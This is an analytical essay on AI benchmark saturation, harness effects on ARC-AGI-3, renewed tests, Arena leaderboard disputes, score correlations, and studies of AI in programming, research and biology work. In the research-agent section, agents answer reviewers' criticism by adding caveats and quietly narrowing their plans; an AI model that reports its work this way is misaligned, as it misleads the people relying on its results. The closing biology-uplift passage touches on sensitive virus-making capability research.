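ARC Prize's harness gave every model no tools and the same short prompt, which stated that the model was playing a game and that its goal was to win. Each reply, containing the model's next action and any notes, carried over to the next turn. But GPT-5.6 Sol does much of its thinking in hidden text before it replies, and the harness discarded that text after every action. The model kept its past actions and brief notes but lost the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

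The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so if every turn adds a full screen, the conversation can hold at most 42 screens. The sixth level of the public game vc33 takes about 50 actions, so even a model that played well could lose the level's first screens before finishing it.

OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One retains the hidden reasoning between turns. The other, called compaction, summarises old material when the conversation gets too long. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

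This is good evidence that the harness was limiting the model's performance, because the model and the games stayed the same. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the settings, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The 38.3% also isn't comparable with Claude Opus 5's 30.16%, which is for the harder semi-private games. In the original harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

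### Why ARC Prize kept its harness simple

OpenAI argues that a test should use a model the way its developer trains and sells it, because those settings best match real use. ARC Prize wants to compare models under identical conditions, which it defended as fair in a reply to OpenAI reported by The Decoder. It also expects a future general intelligence to manage without help designed for the task. There was also a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of programming interface that lacked features of Anthropic's. If it had, the settings would have been nominally the same but would have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

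ARC Prize also had experimental reasons for distrusting harnesses. Before launch, researchers built harnesses for three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and ARC Prize then tested them on the whole public set. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model write Python code to search its record of earlier moves. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, the model scored 0.0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that success with a specially built harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

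The example shows only that a harness can add 97 points on one game and nothing on another. The researchers built theirs for three other games, so it did carry over to one new game, tr87. The game where it failed, bp35, was also much harder for people, as only 2 of 14 players completed it, compared with 6 of 12 for tr87. The uneven result is a good reason to keep game-specific help out of an official ranking. But OpenAI's two settings, retained reasoning and compaction, contain no advice about games, and developers use them for any long task, so ARC Prize's case against hand-made strategies has little force against them.

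Results from the 2026 contest also suggest that hand-made strategies add little. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to Tufa Labs, for a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code. The team found that hand-made tools made the model worse and that its gains came from better base models and from using images. The third-placed entry included a system for generating several possible actions and choosing between them, but its best run had that system turned off. The entrant also found that scores on the public games did not reliably predict scores on the hidden ones.

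### Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in the Standard harness, where only the model's own notes carry over, and in the Provider Adapter. The adapter uses the developer's memory features, which for Astra are preserved reasoning and compaction. The table shows the score on the semi-private games and the total cost, to the nearest $1,000, at each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much hidden thinking the model does.

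| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. With effort set to none, the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain probably came from keeping a fuller record of the game, since there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting.

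In the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning puts more of its thinking into its visible notes, which this harness keeps. ARC Prize does not report testing this explanation.

The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. ARC Prize found that Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level in both harnesses, across the public and semi-private games. On those, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) and were about 3.7 times faster. The run that scored 99.9% still cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per attempted game, plus bonuses. All twelve runs cost more than $10,000, the limit for systems shown on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

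Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had published that comparison, later explained that the two scores came from different harnesses. When both models use the Standard harness, the gap shrinks from 92 points to 55. Memory settings do not explain the remaining gap, because GPT-5.6 Sol had similar features when it scored 38.3% on the easier public games. The harness therefore explains much of Astra's high score, but the model had also improved a great deal.

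The Standard score is more useful for ranking models under the same conditions, and the adapter score is a better guide to what a customer could get from Astra. ARC Prize now reports both. It had partly predicted this outcome in its paper, where it expected the most general ideas from outside harnesses to end up in commercial products.

### Fewer actions than people

In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, but found that once a leading model works out the rules, it usually needs about as many actions as a person or fewer.

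Astra's notes show part of how it did this. It recorded objects, coordinates and rules in its own shorthand, along with the sequence of moves it planned. In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code, Astra wrote tools for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added one for combat and one to predict the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

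The adapter comparison is closer, but it still favours the model in some ways. Astra could reason at length before each move without affecting its score, and it had a written record of the game to work from. People had a 20-minute soft limit per game and earned a bonus for solving it however many actions they took, so they had little reason to stop and think when they could try another key. The result is strong evidence that Astra needs little experience of a new game, but not that it learns as efficiently as a person or could learn other kinds of task as quickly.

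### After the test was saturated

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. After Astra's result, the foundation called the model meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. This is consistent with Chollet's statement, because learning one narrow kind of game efficiently falls well short of being able to learn any skill a human can. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and suggested that people might later say AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model.

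Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers and benchmark makers warned that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. That doesn't match ARC Prize's account, in which the adapter changes what the model remembers but adds no strategies for the games. A more serious uncertainty is whether developers trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize can keep game-specific help out of its harness but cannot inspect the training data. The semi-private games have also passed through the developers' servers many times, which carries a small risk of leaks.

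Claude Haiku 5.5's low score is weak evidence that practice on generated games does not fully explain the high score of Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model. Haiku scored 2.82% in October, and Fable scored 97.72% a month later. If such practice were enough for a high score, Anthropic could have given it to both models. But the company may have trained them differently, and a smaller model may gain less from the same practice.

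By late November, at least five models had passed 97%, including GPT-6 Astra in the adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first to reach 100%, which ARC Prize confirmed, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). If each of the 55 games is treated as either solved or failed, a score of 97.5% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the five are hard to tell apart. A broader index from Artificial Analysis reverses the order of two of them, with 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

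ARC Prize is considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself, and open-ended innovation. Case and Danger already use the name ARC-AGI-4 for a test of open-ended innovation and sketch how their puzzle solver might approach it. Such a test would need a different score, because RHAE counts the actions needed to reach a fixed winning state, and an open-ended task has no such state.

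## Tests that are renewed: fresh questions, generated tasks and live opponents

ARC Prize has replaced its puzzle test twice, and models soon caught up each time. Other test makers try to avoid this by renewing a test while people are using it. A static test can lose its value because its answers leak, the best models reach its ceiling, or developers train models for its kind of question. Renewal is a good defence against leaked answers but does less about the other two problems.

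### Questions newer than the model

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) takes its problems from programming contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. For each problem, the model writes a program that must give the right output on every hidden test, about 17 per problem. Each problem is labelled with the date of its contest. To test a model whose training data ends in November 2023, an evaluator uses only problems from later contests. If the developer doesn't publish a cutoff date, the evaluator uses the model's release date instead.

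The dates also help show whether a model's scores fell because earlier answers had leaked or because later questions were harder. On LeetCode problems, a DeepSeek model's scores fell sharply for contests after August 2023, GPT-4o's after October 2023, and those of Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, after January 2024. If harder contests were the only cause, all three models' scores should have fallen from the same date.

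Models can still train for the format of dated problems by practising on thousands of old ones. Using dated problems also doesn't make a test harder. Jain and colleagues left out problems that were probably too hard for the best models of 2024, which made their test more useful at first but left less room for later models to improve. *LiveCodeBench Pro* uses harder problems from Codeforces and student olympiads. In 2025, the best model without outside tools solved 53% of its medium problems and none of its hard ones.

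The method also works only while somebody keeps adding problems. Each release of LiveCodeBench includes the earlier ones, and the total grew from 400 problems in the first to 880 in the fifth, according to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms. The sixth has 1,055 problems, the newest from April 2025. It was still the latest release in July 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru, and *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, used it in September. LiveCodeBench has in effect become a static test, because it contains no fresh problems for a model with training data from after April 2025.

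### Questions that have no answer yet

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI systems for the probability of events that have not happened yet. The organisers score each forecast when the outcome is known. The answers cannot leak beforehand because they do not exist when the system makes its forecast.

A common measure for such tests is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the true probability of an event is q, the expected score is

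(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses this formula to show that forecasters do best by reporting their honest beliefs. No forecaster can remove the second term, which is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and 0.09 for one with a 90% chance. The best achievable score therefore depends on which events are in the test, and nobody knows exactly what it is.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also relay early ForecastBench results. Leading models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo scored about 0.136, or 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on questions from prediction markets. The general public scored 0.121, and superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, scored 0.096. These figures are second-hand and the models are old. A commenter on the institute's announcement of a later update objected that ForecastBench compares one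 model with the median of many superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one of them. This objection matters for claims about machines overtaking people, but much less for comparisons between models.

A model can get a good score by repeating the market price, as the improvement from 0.136 to 0.122 suggests. Foresight Arena prevents this by subtracting the model's Brier score from the market's, so that a copied price scores zero. But real differences in skill are small compared with the luck in individual events. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02 over the market requires about 350 resolved questions, and that an advantage of 0.01 requires four times as many. Some of those questions take months to resolve, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

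### Questions written against a model

Dynabench, which Kiela and colleagues introduced in 2021, was an early attempt to keep a test difficult as models improve. People write questions while a current model answers them, and try to find ones that it gets wrong but another person would get right. Other people check the answers. When a better model arrives, the writers start a new round against it.

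Keeping only the questions that a current model fails gives each round of a test some headroom, at least against that model, but it distorts comparisons. Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of all candidate questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If the organisers keep only the questions that A fails, A scores 0% and B still scores 80%, although the models are equally good. Using several models to select the questions reduces this bias, but any model left out of the selection keeps an advantage.

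Akhtar and colleagues suggest that tests whose questions keep changing, such as Dynabench, may resist saturation, but they do not measure whether such tests do.

### Questions generated by a program

Human writers are slow and expensive, so some test makers use programs to write questions. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024), a test of 1,000 questions in six categories such as mathematics, language and reasoning, includes generated logic puzzles. In one example from the paper, three people stand in a line, each with a different food, nationality and hobby. Two of the clues are that the person who likes garlic is on the far left, and that the Chinese person stands between the one who likes cucumber and the one who likes puzzles. The model has to work out the Thai person's hobby.

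There are 6 ways to assign each of the three attributes, or 216 arrangements. With five people and five attributes, there are about 25 billion. A program can therefore generate new puzzles without limit and make them harder by adding people. It also produces the right answer to each one, so the answer key has no errors unless the program has a bug.

None of this stops a developer from generating a million similar puzzles and training a model on them, as happened with ARC-style grids. A test with an easy generator also saturates, because a model that can solve every three-person puzzle will solve a thousand new ones too. To address this, White and colleagues replace the oldest and easiest tasks first and aim for questions on which the top models succeed 30% to 70% of the time.

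*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes FABench, a more recent generator that produces forecasting questions about the recent past. Someone chooses a date, and an AI agent looks for events that were still unresolved then. For regular announcements, a template turns each event into a question, such as whether the first estimate of British economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 would exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. The tested model can search only for material published before the chosen date, which is 1 July 2026 in the first release. Because the outcomes are already known, the model gets a score immediately, without the wait that ForecastBench requires.

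The drawback is that leaks become possible again. A set of questions expires once developers train models on data from after its date, and someone must then run the program again to produce a set with a later date. In the first release, the question-writing process also had access to some of the outcomes, contrary to the design.

Scores have stagnated among the recent models that Wang and colleagues tested with search tools. Five of the eight scored between 57 and 58 on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. The difference between 57 and 58 is less than 0.01 in Brier score. If the noise is similar to that in Foresight Arena, it would take well over 1,000 questions to tell two models with those scores apart reliably, and the release has 287.

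### Opponents in place of an answer key

In a tournament, each model's result depends on the strength of the others. Chess organisers use the Elo system, in which a player's expected share of the points against an opponent is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64% and a lead of 400 to 91%. There is no answer key to leak and no highest possible rating, since a stronger model can keep beating the previous leader. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led a chess leaderboard of 264 models with a rating of 1874, according to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*.

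That rating describes strength relative to the other players in the pool, and it means little outside the pool unless some opponents have known ratings elsewhere. A developer can also train a model specifically to play chess, so a chess tournament can separate models for a long time and still measure only a narrow skill.

### Human voters and the dispute over Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model then estimates a rating for each system from all the votes, allowing for the strength of its opponents. Visitors keep bringing new prompts, so memorised answers are of little use. Developers can still train a model to please the voters, who may prefer a certain style or length.

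*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. A developer could see the ratings of all its variants and publish only the best one.

To find out how much luck can affect a score, the team submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out in its reply that the difference is within the margin of error, but a developer who can choose between two scores will choose the higher one. The margins were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. With 27 identical copies, the best score would on average be about 20 points too high through luck alone.

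Larger estimates in the paper are less reliable. The summary of one simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Arena replied that the simulation did not use Arena's data and that the size of the gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen. Arena's own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

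Both sides have a stake, as Arena runs the leaderboard and many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on it. Arena is right that fresh votes remove the luck, but private testing still gives developers the advantage of learning which variant voters actually prefer. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which were rated 1097 and 1059. Some of that gap may be luck, but any real difference will remain after fresh votes. Arena considers private testing a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, but that is true only if the variant voters prefer is also better at other work.

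Singh and colleagues tested this indirectly by varying the share of Arena data in a model's training set. Raising it from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show a gain of that size among human voters. Still, it shows that training on such data can raise a score without a matching improvement elsewhere. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena data, so they had far more opportunity to train on it than small laboratories did.

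Arena has changed some of its rules. In October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* stated that a privately tested model's score stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. Developers may still test several variants and withdraw them, although Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result permanently.

### Comparing scores from different editions

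Scores on a renewed test are harder to compare than scores on a static one, because a difference between two scores may come from the models or from the questions. Suppose half the questions in the January edition are easy, but only a quarter of those in the July edition. An old model gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, and a new model gets 94% and 60%. The old model would score 70% on the January edition and the new model 68.5% on the July edition, even though the new model is better at both kinds of question.

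| Model | January edition | July edition |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 60% |
| New model | 77% | 68.5% |

If the evaluator tests the old model only in January, when it scores 70%, and the new one only in July, when it scores 68.5%, the new model seems to be 1.5 points worse. But the old model, unchanged, scores only 60% when it is run again in July, so the July edition must be harder for it. On the same July questions, the new model is 8.5 points ahead.

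Adding the 10 points back to every July score would overcorrect for stronger models, which lose less when a test gets harder. The new model would get 78.5%, when it would have scored 77% in January. Testing several models of different strength on both editions allows a better conversion. More questions also make the measured drop more reliable. A 10-point drop is only 1.5 times its standard error with 100 questions in each edition, but almost five times with 1,000.

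Comparing a shared model's scores can also be misleading if its developer trained it on the January questions, because its score will fall in July even if the new edition is no harder. The evaluator should choose models whose training ended before either edition was released, and use the same settings each time. Repeating some old questions in the new edition is another way to compare the two, but those questions may have leaked in the meantime.

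White and colleagues planned to replace about a sixth of LiveBench's questions at each update. After two updates, the average score of the models that had taken every edition had dropped by about 1.2%, so the test had become slightly harder. The rankings hardly changed between successive editions, with a correlation above 0.997. That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the first update only added 90 questions and the second replaced 132, leaving more than three quarters of the latest edition unchanged. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* notes that each release has a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules, which makes comparisons within a release valid.

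Forecasting scores from two benchmarks are hard to compare when no model has been tested on both. The leading group on FABench, which includes GPT-6 Astra, has Brier scores of about 0.18, worse than the early ForecastBench figures of 0.122 and 0.136 for models such as GPT-4 Turbo. The gap more likely reflects different questions than a decline in forecasting ability over two years of rapid progress.

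### Do renewed tests separate models for longer?

LiveCodeBench has the most complete recent scores. The following results, for 1 September 2026, come from the *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests the models itself.

| Place | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.52% |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.78% |
| 3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.48% |
| 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 88.65% |
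| 10 | Qwen 3.8 Max | 87.85% |
| 21 | GPT-5 Mini | 86.61% |
| 52 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.60% |

If Vals AI used all 1,055 problems, the 1.9-point gap between first and fifth place is smaller than the 2.6 points needed for statistical significance. GPT-5 Mini, an older and smaller model, scores 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is unlikely to reflect their general programming ability. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote much shorter answers, so the settings may explain part of the difference. Vals AI considers the test saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

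Stanford AIMS's database, *LiveCodeBench*, however, lists the test as unsaturated, which fits Hudson's results. Different sets of models or different settings could account for the disagreement. Artificial Analysis' *LiveCodeBench Benchmark* gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 91.7%, while Vals AI gives Gemini 3 Pro 86.4%. That 5.3-point difference is twice the gap between first and tenth place on Vals AI's list.

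LiveCodeBench remained useful longer than HumanEval, the older set of short exercises, but this may be because its problems were harder from the start rather than because they were renewed. In 2024, Jain and colleagues found models that did well on HumanEval and poorly on LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench also reached its present state after the updates had stopped, so it is weak evidence of how a test would fare if its makers kept adding problems.

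LiveBench is a less favourable case, because Akhtar and colleagues found the near-tie well below full marks despite its fresh questions. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that Arena still adds models and now has separate leaderboards for agents and web development, but continued use doesn't prove that the votes distinguish the best systems. A 17-point lead, the gap between the two identical copies, corresponds to winning just 52% of votes.

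The evidence that renewal delays saturation is thin. Akhtar and colleagues recommend renewing tests, but their study does not track changes to a test's questions. A proper comparison would take two sets of problems from the same source, freeze one, keep renewing the other at the same difficulty, and run the same models on both for several years.

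## Do high scores carry over to other tests and to real work?

A renewed benchmark shows whether models can answer new questions of the same kind, but not whether their ability extends to other tests or to the work of a programmer or scientist. Evidence on that comes from correlations between benchmarks and from studies of AI in real tasks.

### A common factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on at least 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

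Factor analysis is a way to find out how few hidden quantities could account for such correlations. Psychologists developed it for tests of people. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains how to apply it to AI, with benchmarks as the test items and models as the people taking them. If there is only one common factor, a model's score on a benchmark is

score = loading × common factor + specific part

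The scores and the factor are each standardised to a variance of 1. The loading shows how closely a benchmark follows the factor, and its square is the share of the differences between models' scores that the factor explains. A loading of 0.9 gives 81%, and a loading of 0.6 gives 36%. The specific part covers everything else, including noise.

Estimates of how much of the variance in scores a single factor explains across all benchmarks range from about half to 90%. A 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the factor explained 65.6% of the variance, with an average loading of 0.81. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) gives almost 70% for another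 collection of results. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used estimates for many missing scores, gives the lowest figure, about half. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives the highest, 90%, and puts the usual range for people at 40% to 60%.

That 90% rests on only 19 models and five benchmarks, and a small number of benchmarks makes the share look larger. The analysis used principal component analysis, a related method that doesn't set aside the specific part. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the largest component explains

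(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the variance. With 15 benchmarks and Epoch AI's median of 0.73, that is 75%. Five benchmarks with no correlation at all would still give 20%.

One factor explains most of the differences between models, but probably not all of them. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* found up to three components that were larger than expected from random data. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), a single factor fitted the results well, but the mathematics tests were more alike than that factor could explain.

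### Why correlation does not prove transfer

These correlations do not show that training a model on mathematics also makes it better at programming. Newer models usually have more training in everything, and that alone would make their scores rise together.

Suppose that two skills have nothing in common, but developers train each generation of models harder on both. A model's score on each test then consists of a level set by its release date and an unrelated part. If the levels have a standard deviation of 20 points and the unrelated parts have one of 10, the correlation across all models is

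20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8

Among models released at the same time, the correlation is zero. Epoch AI similarly warns that, in its own figures, benchmarks with results from many years tend to correlate more strongly. The same problem affects single-number measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the index and calls the assumption of a single capability oversimplified.

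Epoch AI's essay on "Claudiness" describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

The essay finds a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, much smaller component. Models that score high on it are good at multi-step computer tasks but weaker at vision and at FrontierMath Tier 4. The top five were all Claude models, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. However, the component was only borderline significant, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

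A developer could test whether training on mathematics improves programming by training two models that differ only in how much mathematics they were trained on, then comparing them at programming. Outsiders can instead give models a new test of something unusual, although they rarely know what a model was trained on. ARC-AGI-3 was such a test to some extent, and some models that did well on the earlier ARC puzzles did badly on it. A strong common factor among existing benchmarks is therefore only limited evidence that a model that does well on them will do well on the next one.

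### A trial with experienced programmers

METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, studied programmers directly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 16 developers to list real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

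The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects very well and worked on large, complicated programs. The models were unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the models' suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to AI-written code.

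A model that often succeeds may still save no time. Suppose a change takes an hour to write by hand, while asking a model for it and checking the answer takes 25 minutes. If the answer is usable 40% of the time and the developer otherwise writes the change by hand, the work takes 25 + 0.6 × 60 = 61 minutes on average. At 80%, the average falls to 37 minutes, so better reliability could turn a slight slowdown into a large gain.

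METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. Still, AI had probably become more useful to the returning developers, because the change from 19% more time in the first trial to 18% less in the second is about 2.4 times its standard error, assuming that the trials are independent and that each estimate has a 95% interval.

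METR thinks the second trial underestimates the gain, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save 4 of the 20 hours, or 20%. If the developer withholds those four tasks, the trial measures no saving.

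### Whether maintainers would accept the code

The first trial seemed to conflict with SWE-bench Verified, on which the best models of early 2025 completed 40% to 52% of the tasks without help. But the benchmark uses automatic tests, while maintainers decide which changes a real project accepts. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes written by AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

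The maintainers did not know who had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% counted as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the share of tasks with an acceptable solution was 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

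Some of the rejected changes did not fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a change after a review, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better work. Better instructions might have prevented many of the problems.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the automatic tests. It checked this on 27 tasks and found one exception. But OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found many tests that reject correct solutions, so the assumption may somewhat overstate the gap between benchmark scores and maintainers' approval rates. The evidence that this gap is growing is weak. Approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error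 of 12.1, among models that led the benchmark when they were released.

### From more code to more software

Even good code does not help users until somebody reviews, combines and releases it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked this process for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool between 2022 and 2026 with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows developers' output after they adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone.

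| Measure | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work, such as reviewing, that AI has not sped up as much. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other.

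A simplified version of their model shows what 0.25 implies. Let A be the amount of AI-assisted code and H the amount of human review, both equal to 1 at the start and, for this example, equally important. Output is then

(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A rises to 2.8 while H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even an infinite A would raise output by only 26%, so better models would bring little further gain unless they also reduced the need for human review.

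The comparison was not randomised, so developers may have adopted AI just as they were about to start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by comparing activity before adoption and by applying the same method to tools without AI. A 30% rise in releases is a large gain for most workplaces. The number of new apps also grew in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

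### Research without an answer key

Programming tasks usually come with a clear goal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions where part of the job is to decide what would count as an answer. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when new tables of data no longer resemble those a model was built to handle.

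For each of the two questions, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a paper good enough for the conference. It had six days, access to graphics processors and $3,000 to spend on the model. The original researchers reviewed the papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. Their first ideas resembled those of the original researchers, but they abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. When AI reviewers pointed out basic weaknesses, the agents added caveats instead of designing better experiments. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for the model unspent.

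Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for coding agents. The new agent found a real dataset, whereas the first had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to data, but its experiments were again too small and contributed nothing new. It also spent all its money in just over two days, so poor planning did not always mean stopping early.

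Two questions are too few to establish a success rate. If agents could answer half of all such questions well, they would still fail both a quarter of the time. The reviewers may also have been biased, because they knew that AI had written the papers and had already chosen their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the team were known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. But bias alone is unlikely to explain the low scores, because the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance either.

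### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Leading models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, which has raised concern that they could help beginners acquire dangerous skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that represent steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

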